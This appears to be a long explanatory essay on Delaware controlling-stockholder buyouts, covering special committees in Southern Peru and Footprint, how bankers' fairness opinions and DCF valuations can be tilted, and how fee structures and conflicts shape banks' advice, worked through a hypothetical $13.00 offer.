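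Nine days after the presentation, Southern Peru's board formed a special committee. Leo Strine, who then headed the Court of Chancery, found in *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2011) that the committee's "duty and sole purpose" was "to evaluate" the deal. The board let the committee hire advisers but gave it no express power to negotiate or look at alternatives. Strine described the members as competent people who met often and hired leading advisers, including the bank Goldman Sachs.

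In June, Goldman compared the shares Southern Peru would give, which had a market value of $3.1 billion, with Minera, which it valued at no more than about $1.7 billion. Goldman never showed the committee that comparison again. Later that month, it estimated Southern Peru's value from its expected future cash flows. Its middle estimate was $2.06 billion, although the stock market valued the company at $3.19 billion. The committee members found this comforting and began to value the two companies relative to each other, using the lower figure for Southern Peru.

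Southern Peru had 80 million shares. At the market price of just under $40 a share, it could have paid $1.7 billion for Minera with about 43 million shares. At Goldman's lower estimate of $25.75 a share, the same payment took 66 million shares. The extra 23 million shares had a market value of more than $900 million, and the defendants never disputed that Southern Peru could have sold its shares at the market price.

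In July the committee offered 52 million shares, worth about $2.1 billion. Grupo México asked for more than 80 million, then came down to 67 million. In September the committee offered 64 million, with two protections: a right for either side to walk away if Southern Peru's share price moved outside a 20% band, and a majority-of-the-minority vote. Grupo México refused both. By October 8 the committee had given up both protections and accepted 67 million shares, worth $3.56 billion on the day it agreed. In dollar terms, that was more than Grupo México had first asked for. To justify the increase from 64 million, the committee obtained a $105 million reduction in the limit on Minera's debt and a $100 million special dividend, which reduced the value of Southern Peru's shares.

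Instead of the minority vote, the parties agreed to require approval from two-thirds of all shares. Grupo México could reach that level with the support of either of two other large holders. One of them, Cerro, owned 14.2% and wanted to sell, but it needed Grupo México's cooperation to register its shares for public sale. Cerro's representative, Harold Handelsman, was on the committee and negotiated the registration while the committee negotiated the merger. He stepped aside only for the final vote, which was 3–0. Strine did not find that he acted in bad faith, but held that Cerro's wish to sell "compromised his effectiveness".

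Another member, Luis Miguel Palomino, held his seat because Peruvian pension funds that owned a large part of the public shares had recommended him to Grupo México. His selection was close to what Bebchuk and Hamdani propose, and he voted for the deal. Southern Peru is only one case, and Grupo México still made the nomination. But Handelsman's position shows that a director who answers to a minority investor is also affected by that investor's problems.

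The parties signed on October 21, 2004, for a fixed 67.2 million shares, then worth $3.1 billion. Before shareholders voted, Southern Peru reported 2004 earnings 37% above the forecast Goldman had used, while Minera's earnings were slightly below its forecast. The committee could still have withdrawn its recommendation, but it did not ask Goldman to update its analysis. When the deal closed in April 2005, the shares were worth $3.75 billion.

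Strine concluded that the committee "fell victim to a controlled mindset". The members thought their only options were to make Grupo México's deal work or refuse it. If they believed their shares were overpriced, he wrote, they could have asked Grupo México to buy Southern Peru at a premium instead. The narrow mandate probably contributed to this mindset, since members sounded unsure of their powers when they testified. But it can't be the full explanation, because they negotiated anyway and still accepted a price that their own bank's first analysis did not support.

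Strine found the deal unfair and ordered Grupo México to pay $1.263 billion plus interest, according to Potter Anderson's *In re S. Peru Copper Corp. S'holder Derivative Litig*. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in August 2012. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Supreme Court Affirms Damages and Fee Award in Southern Peru* (2012) puts the total at more than $2 billion with interest, and the lawyers' fees at $304 million. The committee members paid nothing. He had dismissed them before trial because the company's charter protected directors from damages for carelessness and the plaintiff had not shown disloyalty.

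Under the 2025 statute, a committee's approval alone could protect the same purchase, but this committee would not qualify because the board never expressly authorised it to negotiate and reject the deal. If the resolution had included that authority, the plaintiff would have had to show that the members were uninformed, grossly negligent or acting in bad faith, and he might well have lost.

### Footprint, a committee that could not refuse

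Footprint, the packaging company in *Guilbeau*, needed money in early 2023 after a planned merger collapsed. Three investment funds that owned stock and had representatives on its board were likely to offer it. The board formed a three-member committee to consider such offers. Laster (2026) wrote in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc* that the committee could recommend accepting or rejecting a proposal, but the board kept the decision and the committee "did not have the power to say 'no'".

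This account comes from the investors' complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. On March 17, the company considered the funds' proposal to invest up to $500 million, and the committee recommended it the same day. Ten days later an outside firm, Shuler Capital, offered to buy at least 80% of the company at a valuation of $670 million, invest $545 million and pay off $180 million of liabilities. The committee never spoke to Shuler. Apollo, a large investment firm, made a verbal offer at a valuation of $1 billion, and nobody pursued it. The board accepted the funds' money at a valuation of $500 million, half the valuation it had used for loans in January. If the company were later sold for $1.2 billion, early investors who did not put in more money would get back 4% of their investment.

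On May 11, 2026, Laster let the fairness claims against the directors go ahead because half of the ten-member board had conflicts. The new statute did not apply to the case, and Footprint could not have used the presumption for listed companies anyway, because it was private.

Southern Peru's committee bargained for months and then gave in, while Footprint's had little bargaining power because the funds knew that the board would decide. Giving Footprint's committee a veto might not have changed the result, since it favoured the funds' deal. One of its members held the seat reserved for the class of stock that the early investors owned, but by 2023 the funds were among the largest holders of that class. If public investors choose a director, the largest of them may in practice make the choice, and their interests can differ from those of the rest.

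The 2025 statute does not fully close this gap, because its requirement that the committee have express power to reject the deal applies only when the other side is a controlling stockholder.

### Founding terms for the $13.00 offer

The example board leaves out the consultant and the investor. It appoints the banker and the professor, and fills a new seat with a candidate proposed by the pension fund that owns 2 million of the public shares. The fund has no other business with the parent, a point that the board checks because of Cerro. The board's resolution could then set these terms:

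1. The board has reviewed each member's financial, professional and social ties to the company, the parent and the parent's senior managers. It has recorded them in the minutes and determined that each member is disinterested. Members must report any new tie within two days.
2. The committee alone may negotiate with the parent about the buyout. The chief executive and other managers may discuss it with the parent only if the committee agrees.
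3. The committee may reject any offer, finally and for any reason it thinks good. The board will not approve a buyout by the parent that the committee has not recommended.
4. The committee may consider alternatives, including a special dividend, a sale to another buyer and no deal at all. (The parent can refuse to sell its 60%, so the committee may never get a rival bid, but it can still find out what one would be worth.)
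5. The committee chooses its own lawyers and bankers, and the company pays them.
6. Managers must give the committee every forecast they have prepared in the past two years and must not show its analysis to the parent.
7. The committee sets its own timetable. If the parent says that its offer expires on Friday, the committee may let it expire.
8. Any agreement must depend on a majority of the votes cast by the public stockholders. The committee may not give up this condition in exchange for a higher price.
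9. Until the stockholders vote, the committee may ask for a new valuation, withdraw its recommendation and end the agreement.
10. Each member receives a fixed fee, set now, whether or not a deal follows.

The board cannot bind the parent by resolution, so before discussing the price, the committee should ask the parent to promise two things in writing. The first is that any deal will be conditioned on the stockholder vote. The second is that the parent will not use its 60% to remove a committee member while the offer is open or for a year afterwards. If the parent refuses the second promise, the professor will know that he could lose his seat for saying no.

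## How a fairness opinion is made and how much room it leaves

The committee that handles the $13.00 offer will choose its own bankers and almost certainly ask them for a fairness opinion. Some boards bought these letters earlier (UOP had one in 1978), but they became standard practice after the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Smith v. Van Gorkom* in 1985.

### Trans Union's Saturday meeting

Trans Union leased railcars and had more tax credits than it could use. In September 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, began to consider selling the company. His finance chief, Donald Romans, had roughly calculated how much debt a buyer could repay from Trans Union's cash. A price of $50 a share looked very easy to finance and $60 very difficult. Van Gorkom, who was close to retirement, said he would take $55 for his own 75,000 shares.

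Van Gorkom then asked the company's controller whether a buyer who paid $55 a share, or $690 million in all, could repay the loans within five years. The controller said the buyer could repay nearly all of them. Without consulting his board, Van Gorkom took the price and a financing plan to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed to $55 within days and wanted the board's answer by Sunday, September 21. The court later found no competent evidence that a share was worth $55, apart from the history of the share price and Van Gorkom's long experience at the company.

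The directors met on the Saturday. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes and did not mention how he had arrived at $55 or that he had proposed it himself. The draft agreement came too late for anyone to study. Van Gorkom had not invited Salomon Brothers, the company's investment bank. Romans had a second study that put the price in a leveraged buyout (a purchase made mostly with borrowed money) at $55 to $65. He had told the other senior managers that $55 was too low. Van Gorkom neither read the study nor asked Romans to bring it to the board. The outside directors were four chief executives and a former business school dean, and none was an investment banker or a trained financial analyst. The board approved the sale after about two hours.

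The Supreme Court held that the directors had not made an informed decision and were liable to the shareholders for the fair value of their stock. Cleveland, in *An Economic and Behavioral Analysis of Investment Bankers When Delivering Fairness Opinions* (2006), interprets the decision as suggesting that a banker's opinion would have protected the directors from liability for carelessness, and reports that demand for opinions then rose. Shaffer, in *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (2019), writes that lawyers and directors have considered fairness opinions "effectively mandatory" ever since.

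A fairness opinion might not have saved Trans Union's shareholders from a poor price. A bank could probably have called $55 fair, since it was the lowest price in Romans's range. That range measured what a buyer could finance, not what the company was worth. The directors would have learned something useful only if the bank had also shown them the range.

### Whose forecasts the bank uses

To evaluate the $13.00 offer, a bank would start with forecasts written by the company's managers. According to CertFuel, a study site for securities exams, the bank typically assumes in its letter that the client's data is accurate and states that it did not independently verify some of that data.

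The forecasts matter as much as anything the bank does with them. In the example, the managers expect the company to generate $100 million in cash next year. If they had written $91 million and every other input had stayed the same, the method described below would have valued the company at $13.00 a share. A bank that accepts the forecast cannot tell if it is 9% too low. The committee also demands older forecasts from the managers. These are a partial check because some may predate the parent's interest in buying.

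### The discounted cash flow, worked through

A discounted cash flow analysis, or DCF, takes the cash a company is expected to produce each year, reduces each amount for time and risk, and adds up the results. The reduction depends on the discount rate, the yearly return investors would demand for taking that risk.

Suppose the example company's $100 million grows by 3% a year forever, and the discount rate is 10%. Next year's $100 million is worth $100 million ÷ 1.10 today, or $90.9 million. The year after, the company produces $103 million, worth $103 million ÷ 1.10², or $85.1 million. Each year's contribution is 1.03 ÷ 1.10, or about 94%, of the one before it, and the whole endless series adds up to a simple formula:

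value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

At a discount rate of 10%, the result is $100 million ÷ 0.07, or $1,429 million. The company has no debt and 100 million shares, so each share is worth $14.29. The same forecast gives $16.67 a share at 9% and $12.50 at 11%.

A bank could reasonably use all three rates and report a range of $12.50 to $16.67. The offer of $13.00 is inside that range, so the bank can sign its letter. The offer is also $1.29 per share below the middle case, a difference of about $51 million across 40 million public shares and $514 for the teacher with 400 shares.

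The bank could also defend the $13.00 price without a range by using a discount rate of about 10.7%. At that rate, the company is worth $100 million ÷ (10.7% − 3%), or about $1,300 million, which is $13.00 a share. Few directors could explain why 10% is a better estimate than 10.7%.

The growth rate affects the value as much as the discount rate does, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The table gives the value per share for small changes in both.

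| Discount rate | 2% growth | 3% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $14.29 | $16.67 | $20.00 |
| 10% | $12.50 | $14.29 | $16.67 |
| 11% | $11.11 | $12.50 | $14.29 |

The offer is higher than three of the nine values and lower than the other six. Growth is especially hard to check because so much of the value lies far in the future. In the 10% case, the first five years of cash are worth $400 million today, and the other 72% of the company's value comes from years beyond a five-year forecast.

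Even a judge with no client to please can change a valuation by adjusting the growth rate. In *DFC Global*, which FindLaw reproduces, the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed a DCF by the Court of Chancery. Correcting a clerical error would have brought the trial judge's value below the deal price. At the shareholders' urging, he then raised the long-term growth rate from 3.1% to 4.0%, which returned the value to about where it had started. The justices found no adequate basis in the record for the higher rate. In the table's example, the same change at a 10% discount rate would add more than $2 to the value of a share.

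### How banks choose the discount rate

Banks usually begin with the capital asset pricing model. It takes the return on a safe investment and adds a premium that depends on how strongly the company's shares move with the market. The banker picks the safe rate, the premium and the period over which to measure the shares' movements, and then often adjusts the result.

Eaton, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Equity*, collected the costs of equity that banks disclosed for 899 takeovers of US public companies between 1993 and 2017. The cost of equity is the return that shareholders require, which for a company without debt is the same as the discount rate. Goldman Sachs used a single rate of 8.6% in one sample filing, while the bank KBW used a range of 10% to 16% in another. Both banks started from the pricing model and adjusted the result for features of the company without disclosing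 the details.

The banks' discount rates were on average 0.75 to 3.46 percentage points higher than those from standard academic models, depending on the model. If a model gave 10% for the example company, adding the smallest gap would cut the value from $14.29 to $12.90, just below the offer. The bankers are not necessarily wrong, because earlier research found that the academic models are poor guides to companies' discount rates. But a bank that wants a lower value can get one by choosing a higher discount rate that is still within normal practice.

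The study's sharpest result concerns management buyouts, in which a company's own managers buy it and gain from a low price. Banks advising those companies used discount rates 4.1 to 5.6 percentage points higher than in other deals, even after Eaton and colleagues controlled for features of the firm and the deal. For the example company, a rate of 14.1% would give a value of about $9. They interpret the higher rates as an effort by managers and their banks to hold the price down. Companies in management buyouts may be riskier in ways the data miss, but four points is a large gap for that to explain. Eaton and colleagues found no significant effect from fees that depend on the deal closing.

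### Comparable companies and deals

Banks rarely rely on a DCF alone. They also look at what investors pay for similar companies. Cleveland reproduces a simple example in which a comparable company earns $20 a share and trades at $100, so a company that earns $10 a share should be worth $50. A related method uses the prices that buyers recently paid for whole companies. Those prices include a premium for control, which the parent will object to paying because it already has control.

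The valuation depends heavily on which companies the bank considers similar. Say that the example company earns $1.00 a share and has seven plausible peers, which trade at 10, 11, 13, 14, 15, 17 and 18 times their earnings. The median is 14, which gives $14.00 a share. A bank that drops the two most expensive companies, perhaps because they are growing faster, gets a median of 13 and a value of $13.00. One that drops the two cheapest gets $15.00. A bank might have honest reasons for choosing any five of the seven.

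### What "fair" means

Banks can defend such different prices because they can choose what counts as a fair price and then how to measure it.

Bebchuk and Kahan list several definitions of a fair price in an acquisition. It might be what the company is worth if nobody buys it, what it would fetch in an auction, or what two independent parties would agree on after bargaining. When a parent buys out a minority's shares, it might also be the market price of those shares. Suppose the example company's shares traded at $10.00 before the offer, and the buyout would save $7 million a year in the costs of being a public company, growing at the same rate as everything else in the example. Those savings are worth $100 million today, or $1 a share. The $13.00 offer looks generous against the market price. It's $1.29 too low if the test is the company's value on its own in the middle case, and $2.29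 too low if the public holders should also get their proportionate part of the savings.

In 1989, bankers asked whether a reasonable board could accept the price when managers favoured a merger, but when managers were fighting a hostile bid, they asked whether it was "adequate", meaning that the company could not get a better one. A bank could therefore call $13.00 fair in a friendly merger and inadequate in a hostile bid without contradicting itself.

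Bebchuk and Kahan illustrate the measurement problem with two analysts who agree that a company will earn $100,000 next year. The first expects profits to grow at 4% and discounts them at 8%, so she values the company at $2.5 million. The second expects 2% growth and discounts at 10%, which gives $1.25 million. An offer of $2 million is a bad deal by the first valuation and a very good one by the second, though neither analyst has made a mistake.

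They also found real cases of this kind. In litigation over Shell Oil, the estimates ran from $53 to $85 a share. In a case about United States Sugar, two experts valued the same shares at $52 and $122, and the judge noted that both had impressive credentials. The investment bank Dillon Read advised the directors of Stokely-Van Camp, a food company, that $55 a share was fair in a management buyout. Quaker Oats later bought the company for $77.

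Bebchuk and Kahan accept that an analyst's many small judgments would roughly cancel out if they were independent, with an optimistic guess about one product offsetting a pessimistic guess about another. But they doubt that the judgments are independent, because analysts tend to be gloomy or cheerful about a whole industry and have reasons to please the managers who hired them. A second opinion from another bank would be of limited help, since the two could differ widely and the shareholders would pay for both.

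### The bank's internal review and the letter

Before a bank sends out an opinion, a committee of its own senior people often reviews it. Bebchuk and Kahan interviewed staff at Shearson Lehman Hutton, a large bank of the 1980s, where a committee reviewed every opinion but had no written guidelines or fixed standards. They thought such committees would catch opinions without a reasonable basis, but did not expect them to correct a bias that earned the bank money, since the committees' job was to protect the bank.

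Regulators tightened the procedure in 2007, when the SEC approved a rule that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's own regulator, had worked on since 2004. Posner explains in *SEC approves FINRA rule 2290 regarding fairness opinions* that FINRA feared shareholders were learning too little about banks' conflicts. According to Mercer Capital's *FINRA Rule 2290 Aims to Increase Transparency of Fairness Opinions*, a bank needs a written procedure for choosing the members of the committee that reviews the opinion, and the review should involve people outside the deal team. The bank also needs a procedure for judging whether its valuation methods are appropriate.

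The current version of FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions* requires a bank that expects public shareholders to see its opinion to disclose whether it advised any party to the deal and whether its pay depends on the deal closing. According to CertFuel, the letter must also disclose whether the bank verified the company's information and whether a committee approved the opinion. The rule does not forbid any of these things. A bank can write that it checked none of the forecasts, and the teacher can read this in the documents for the vote.

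When the telephone company SBC bought AT&T in 2005, Credit Suisse First Boston wrote to AT&T's board that the exchange ratio was "fair, from a financial point of view, to the holders of Company Common Stock". The letter limited the bank's commitment in three ways. The bank was advising the board, not the shareholders who also read the letter. It judged the price and took no position on the legal fairness of the process. Its view applied only as of the date of the letter, which matters when months pass before the vote, as they did at Southern Peru.

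Cleveland also gives examples of prices that were fair but not the best. Goldman Sachs had concluded that Technicolor might sell for slightly more than $23 a share, but a court still found $23 entirely fair. After another merger, a bank's spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that the shareholders had got "not the best deal—but a pretty good deal". Banks customarily write that they are not recommending how any shareholder should vote, though the teacher may well read the letter as a recommendation.

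### Would stating a range help?

Bebchuk and Kahan wanted each bank to state which definition of fairness it used, give a range of fair prices and show how the range changes with the assumptions. Courts would give more weight to opinions that did this, but would not dictate valuation methods. If reasonable values run from $50 to $90, a bank can easily call $55 fair, but if it has to publish a range of $50 to $70, readers can see that $55 is near the bottom. A bank that tries to lower the whole range has to defend increasingly strange assumptions.

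Banks now disclose much more of this, which is how Eaton and colleagues could collect the rates. In the example, public holders could see from a published range of $12.50 to $16.67 that $13.00 is only about an eighth of the way up. But if the bank used rates of 10% to 12%, the range would be $11.11 to $14.29, with a middle case of $12.50, and $13.00 would look like a good price. One extra point on the discount rate is well within the differences that Eaton and colleagues found between banks and standard models. Disclosure works best when someone on the opposing side, such as the committee's own banker, can dispute the rate.

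### What the valuations contain

This much freedom could make banks' valuations worthless. Shaffer tested whether it does, using DCF valuations of US public companies that agreed to takeovers between 2006 and 2016.

A company's valuation is hard to check after its buyer absorbs it. Shaffer found a small group of deals that collapsed unexpectedly after shareholders had received the bank's valuation, usually because regulators objected. Those companies kept trading. Over the medium to long term, the ones that banks had valued more highly earned better returns, even after he accounted for the premium that shareholders had lost. So the banks knew something that the share price did not yet reflect, either from confidential information or from careful analysis.

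For deals that closed, he used the buyer's later performance to work out what the target had been worth to it. The banks' valuations again helped predict that value, even after accounting for the earlier share price. He suspects this is largely because the valuations sometimes include the expected gains from combining the companies.

He then looked for bias in the discount rate, because finance theory and industry practice give some guidance on what it should be. He estimated a normal rate for each company and found that banks departed from it when the agreed price was low. When the agreed premium over the share price was 5 percentage points lower, the discount rate was on average 0.1 point higher. In a typical deal, a 0.1-point increase lowers the valuation by about 1.5 points of premium, which is about 30% of the 5-point drop needed to match the lower price completely.

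At the example's $10.00 share price, 5 percentage points of premium is 50 cents. If the committee bargains badly and accepts $13.00 when it could have had $13.50, then on Shaffer's average the bank's valuation would also drop by about 15 cents, and the price would look 35 cents worse instead of 50. The opinion would still show most of the shortfall, but that is a problem for a committee that needs to see the full amount.

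Some of this pattern has an innocent explanation. If the bankers and the negotiators both learn that a company is riskier than it looks, a lower price and a higher discount rate would both follow. In the peer-reviewed version, *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?* (2024), Shaffer reports that he can distinguish catering to the agreed price from legitimate disagreement over value, and that he finds catering. He also finds that the valuations are informative on average, but warns against taking any single one at face value.

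### Lower valuations when lawsuits are likely

Shaffer also found that the bias had shrunk in recent years, especially among investment banks, and he thought this was likely a response to the court's criticism of Goldman Sachs in *Southern Peru*. That would suggest that court scrutiny makes opinions more honest, but a second study suggests the opposite.

In *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation*, Yost describes research with Claudia Imperatore, Gabriel Pundrich and Rodrigo Verdi. They reasoned that a company expecting a lawsuit over a low price would want its bank's valuation to be low, so that the price looked good by comparison. Two changes in 2007 made it safer and more profitable for shareholders of Delaware companies to ask a court to value their shares. The researchers used these changes to test their idea, comparing the valuations of Delaware companies with those of companies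 incorporated elsewhere, for mergers completed between 2000 and 2015.

They measured the choice of peers by ranking the bank's peer group against every group it could have picked from the same industry. In the example with seven companies, there are 21 possible groups of five, and the bank that reached $13.00 picked one of the six groups that share the lowest median. After 2007, Delaware companies' position in this ranking dropped by 16.2% relative to the sample average, compared with other companies. Their DCF values dropped by 5.2% relative to the deal price. Delaware companies and the others had moved in parallel before 2008, which makes it less likely that something else about Delaware companies caused the change.

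The bank could lower the example's middle case by 5.2%, from $14.29 to about $13.54, by using a discount rate of 10.4%.

The drop was larger where managers' interests conflicted with shareholders', as in management buyouts and going-private deals, and where the chief executive took part in the negotiations and the board had no special committee. Low valuations also seem to have discouraged shareholders from asking courts to value their shares. Such requests rose by 7.0% among Delaware companies with low valuations and by 11.4% among those with high ones. Takeover premiums fell slightly at the companies with low valuations and rose at the others, so shareholders whose banks chose lower-valued peers may have received less money, though the link between valuations and premiums is only a correlation. The main result has further support, because valuations rose again to about their pre-2008 level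 when Delaware court rulings in late 2015 and early 2016 sharply reduced merger lawsuits.

The two studies can be reconciled. A judge who criticises a bank's method, as in *Southern Peru*, gives bankers a reason to be careful with the method. A rise in lawsuits about price gives everyone involved in the deal a reason to make the price look high by lowering the valuation. But Shaffer did not test his explanation directly, so the effect of *Southern Peru* is less certain than that of the 2007 changes.

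For the $13.00 offer, the committee may find the timing of the bank's work easiest to control. It can ask the bank to choose a definition of fairness, a set of peer companies and a discount rate before the parent names its final price, and to record those choices in the minutes. If the bank starts with a 10% discount rate and uses 10.7% in its signed opinion, a director can ask what changed about the company in between.

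## Hiring and paying the advisers, and what studies find

The committee that handles the $13.00 offer also has to agree on its bank's pay. When banks advise companies on mergers, most of their fee is usually contingent, meaning the client owes it only if the deal closes. A bank on those terms gives up most of its fee if it persuades the committee to refuse the offer.

Calomiris and Hitscherich (2005), in *Banker Fees and Acquisition Premia for Targets in Cash Tender Offers*, describe a second worry. The bank may already work for the buyer, or hope to, since a company that buys other companies will need bankers again. In the parent's buyout this pull would be strong. Once the deal closes, the public holders are gone and the parent owns the whole company, so only the parent can hire the bank again. Managers who want a deal may also pick a bank that is likely to support it. And a bank that helped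 to design a deal tends to think it fair even with no money at stake, according to Berger, Geoffroy and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?*

### What one more dollar is worth to the bank

Suppose a bank offers to advise the committee for $1 million when it delivers its letter, $9 million if the buyout closes, and a bonus of 1% of any increase the committee wins over $13.00 a share. The $10 million total is high for a $520 million deal. Calomiris and Hitscherich found an average of $6.4 million for deals worth $500 million to $1 billion, though one bank earned $19.3 million. If the price rises to $14.00, the public holders receive another $40 million and the bank another $0.4 million.

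The bank has to weigh that $0.4 million against the $9 million it loses if the parent walks away, so it gains on average from holding out only if the chance of a collapse is below 0.4 ÷ 9.4, or about 4.3%. If the parent walks away, the public holders still own their shares, which traded at $10.00 before the offer. They risk $3 a share to gain $1, so they should hold out as long as the chance of a collapse is below 25%. At a 10% risk, holding out gains them 60 cents a share on average, or $24 million in all, and costs the bank $540,000 on average.

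The gap widens if the company is worth more than the parent offers. In the middle case of the bank's valuation, a share is worth $14.29 without a deal. The holders should want the committee to refuse $13.00 even if no better offer follows. The bank would give up $9 million by agreeing with them.

The table applies the same test to other fees. The last column gives the highest risk of a collapse at which it still makes sense to hold out for $14.00, assuming the shares would fall back to $10.00 if the deal collapsed.

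| Who is paid, and how | At $13.00 | At $14.00 | No deal | Holds out up to a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: $9 million at closing plus 1% of any increase | $9.0m | $9.4m | $0 | 4.3% |
| Bank: 1% of the total price | $5.2m | $5.6m | $0 | 7.1% |
| Bank: 7.5% of the price above $10.00 | $9.0m | $12.0m | $0 | 25% |
| Bank: flat $3 million | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m | Indifferent |
| Public holders | $520m | $560m | $400m | 25% |

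### Choosing among the fees

Defenders of contingent fees rely on the second row, arguing that the bank and the shareholders want the same thing because a higher price brings a higher fee. The argument is weak in the example, because the bank gets nothing if the deal fails, while the shareholders keep a company worth at least $10.00 a share. It is stronger when several buyers compete, since a bank can then turn down one bid and still expect to be paid on another. Of the 170 deals that Calomiris and Hitscherich studied, 102 involved an auction or more than one interested buyer. In the example, the committee will probably have only one interested buyer because the parent owns 60% of the company.

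With a fee on the premium over $10.00, the bank gains from a sale only when shareholders do, provided a share is worth $10.00 without a deal. If it is worth $14.29, the bank collects $9 million for a sale at $13.00 that costs the public holders about $51 million. If the committee set the base at $14.29, the bank would earn nothing from that sale, but it would earn nothing for a refusal either. To write the contract well, the committee would need to know the company's value, which is what it is hiring the bank to estimate.

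With a flat fee, a refusal costs the bank nothing, but the bank also has no financial reason to push for a higher price, and it may still hope for the parent's future business. Flat fees seem to be cheaper. After allowing for the company's size and riskiness, Calomiris and Hitscherich estimated that a wholly fixed fee was lower than a wholly contingent one by about three-quarters of a percentage point of deal value, or around $4 million on the $520 million buyout. Some of the difference compensates banks on contingent fees for the risk of earning little or nothing, and some probably arises because a bank that only writes an opinion does less work than one that runs a sale. Banks that did not look for other buyers also charged about 0.3 percentage points less, or $1.6 million here, which the committee can point out when it bargains over the fee.

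A committee can also hire a second bank. Fairness opinions cost $500,000 to $750,000 on average in the 2000s, which is little compared with the $40 million at stake in each dollar of the price per share. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, found that the share of target companies with more than one opinion rose from 7% to 25% between 1996 and 2011. Second opinions were more common in large deals, hostile deals and management buyouts. They help most when the two banks have different jobs and contracts. One bank could earn a contingent fee for pressing the parent to pay more, while the other earned a flat fee for telling the committee whether to accept the result. The committee could then ask both banks about any points on which they disagreed.

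### What Rule 5150 makes the bank disclose

FINRA's Rule 5150 lets the client and the bank choose the fee. It requires the bank to disclose in its letter any other significant payment that depends on the closing, which could include a fee for lending to the buyer. The bank must also disclose any material relationship with a party to the deal for which it was paid in the past two years, or for which both sides expect it to be paid later. It must state whether it is giving an opinion on the executives' pay compared with what public shareholders will receive.

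Posner points out that the rule does not necessarily require the bank to disclose how large its contingent fee is. The teacher with 400 shares could therefore learn that part of the bank's pay depends on the closing, but not that this part is 90%.

Banks resisted even this rule. Of the 19 organisations that Berger and colleagues count as lobbying over it, every FINRA member was opposed, while investor groups such as the trade union federation AFL-CIO wanted more protection against conflicts. FINRA made little visible use of the rule once it was in force. The legal scholar Andrew Tuch reviewed its enforcement actions from January 2008 to June 2013 and found no public censure of an investment banker for merger work, although courts were dealing with well-known conflicts in those years. FINRA also takes informal action that it does not publish, so it may have acted against bankers without his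 search finding it.

Berger and colleagues looked for an effect in the disclosures themselves, using takeovers of US public companies between 2000 and 2015, about three-quarters of which involved a fairness opinion. Before late 2007, the SEC required companies to disclose their banks' conflicts in mergers that needed a shareholder vote, but no regulator required it in tender offers. From then on, FINRA's rule covered both. The researchers could therefore compare tender offers under no disclosure rule, mergers under the SEC's rule alone, tender offers under FINRA's rule alone, and mergers under both. They read the filings and graded each disclosure by whether it gave specific details of the conflict.

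Disclosures were better under either regulator than under none. Merger disclosures also improved when FINRA's rule took effect alongside the SEC's. But after 2007, disclosures in mergers, which had two regulators, were worse than those in tender offers, which had one. Berger and colleagues think FINRA relaxes its checks on the banks when it expects the SEC to read the filing. They report that the pattern weakens when the SEC is busiest and strengthens in management buyouts and going-private deals, which the SEC watches more closely. The evidence that FINRA helped is stronger than the evidence against dual oversight, which comes from comparing two kinds of deal. The researchers reweighted the sample to make the companies similar, but that did not remove the differences between mergers and tender offers. Fuller disclosure also does not show that shareholders received a better price.

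### Banks that courts hold responsible

Shareholders can sue a bank that knowingly takes part in a breach of duty by directors. The leading case concerns Rural/Metro, an ambulance company that hired the investment bank RBC Capital Markets and sold itself to the private equity firm Warburg Pincus in 2011. During the sale, RBC tried to win the business of financing Warburg's purchase and hid those efforts from the board. In 2014, Vice Chancellor Laster held RBC liable for aiding and abetting the directors' breaches and ordered it to pay about $76 million. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the next year. Berger and colleagues report that the SEC separately fined the bank $2.5 million for its part in misleading shareholders through the proxy statement. The damages were about thirty times the fine, so private lawsuits probably do more than regulators to make banks careful.

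RBC appears again in *Firefighters' Pension System v. Foundation Building Materials* (2024), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision. Lone Star, a private equity fund, held a majority of the votes in Foundation Building Materials, a distributor that owed it yearly payments under a tax agreement. A change in tax law had cut the value of those payments by about a third, but Lone Star could collect a lump sum, calculated on generous assumptions, if the company was sold. This gave Lone Star a reason to sell that the other shareholders did not share.

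The court took its facts from the complaint. Lone Star's chairman of the board approached RBC, which had received $72.7 million in fees from Lone Star and its affiliates in about three and a half years, and $5.9 million from the company. RBC's first draft contract gave it a percentage of the sale price. After Lone Star commented on the draft, the percentage also applied to Lone Star's lump sum. The board then formed a special committee, which saw the problem and decided to ask for a change, but RBC's terms did not change. At one point RBC asked the committee for permission to advise Lone Star instead on buying out the minority.

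Two years into the process, the committee hired its own bank, Evercore. Evercore asked for $1.5 million for an opinion, a possible bonus of the same size, and 0.4% of the deal's value, again including the lump sum. The committee's lawyers sent the proposal to the company's lawyers, who sent it to Lone Star's directors. Those directors, whose conflict of interest the committee was supposed to check, then commented on the pay of the committee's adviser.

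Including the lump sum added only $448,000 to RBC's fee and $313,600 to Evercore's, and the banks argued that these amounts were too small to matter. Laster asked why Lone Star had made the change if it was trivial, and he let the claims for aiding and abetting go forward against both banks. In remarks that were not part of the ruling, he also wrote that "a special committee's financial advisor should not receive contingent compensation". He reasoned that a bank looking for the best available deal can reasonably take a share of it, but the committee's bank has to be willing to advise against any deal.

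### Fees that Inovalon left out

The Delaware Supreme Court considered a narrower question about the sale of Inovalon, a healthcare software company whose controlling stockholder had a conflict in the deal. It asked whether minority stockholders knew enough about the banks when they voted. The law firm Fried Frank's *M&A/PE Quarterly Newsletter, July 2024* (2024) describes the decision, issued on May 1, 2024. The committee's first bank was also working for the buyer and one of its co-investors on four other deals. The committee kept that bank and hired a second one to compensate.

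The proxy statement for the Inovalon deal gave the first bank's fee, $42 million, and the $15.2 million it had earned from the buyer in the previous two years. It described the bank's pay from the co-investors as "customary compensation", though that pay came to nearly $400 million, about 25 times the disclosed $15.2 million. It also said that the second bank "may" work for the buyer's side in future, when it already did. The court held that the vote was not properly informed and reversed the dismissal of the lawsuit.

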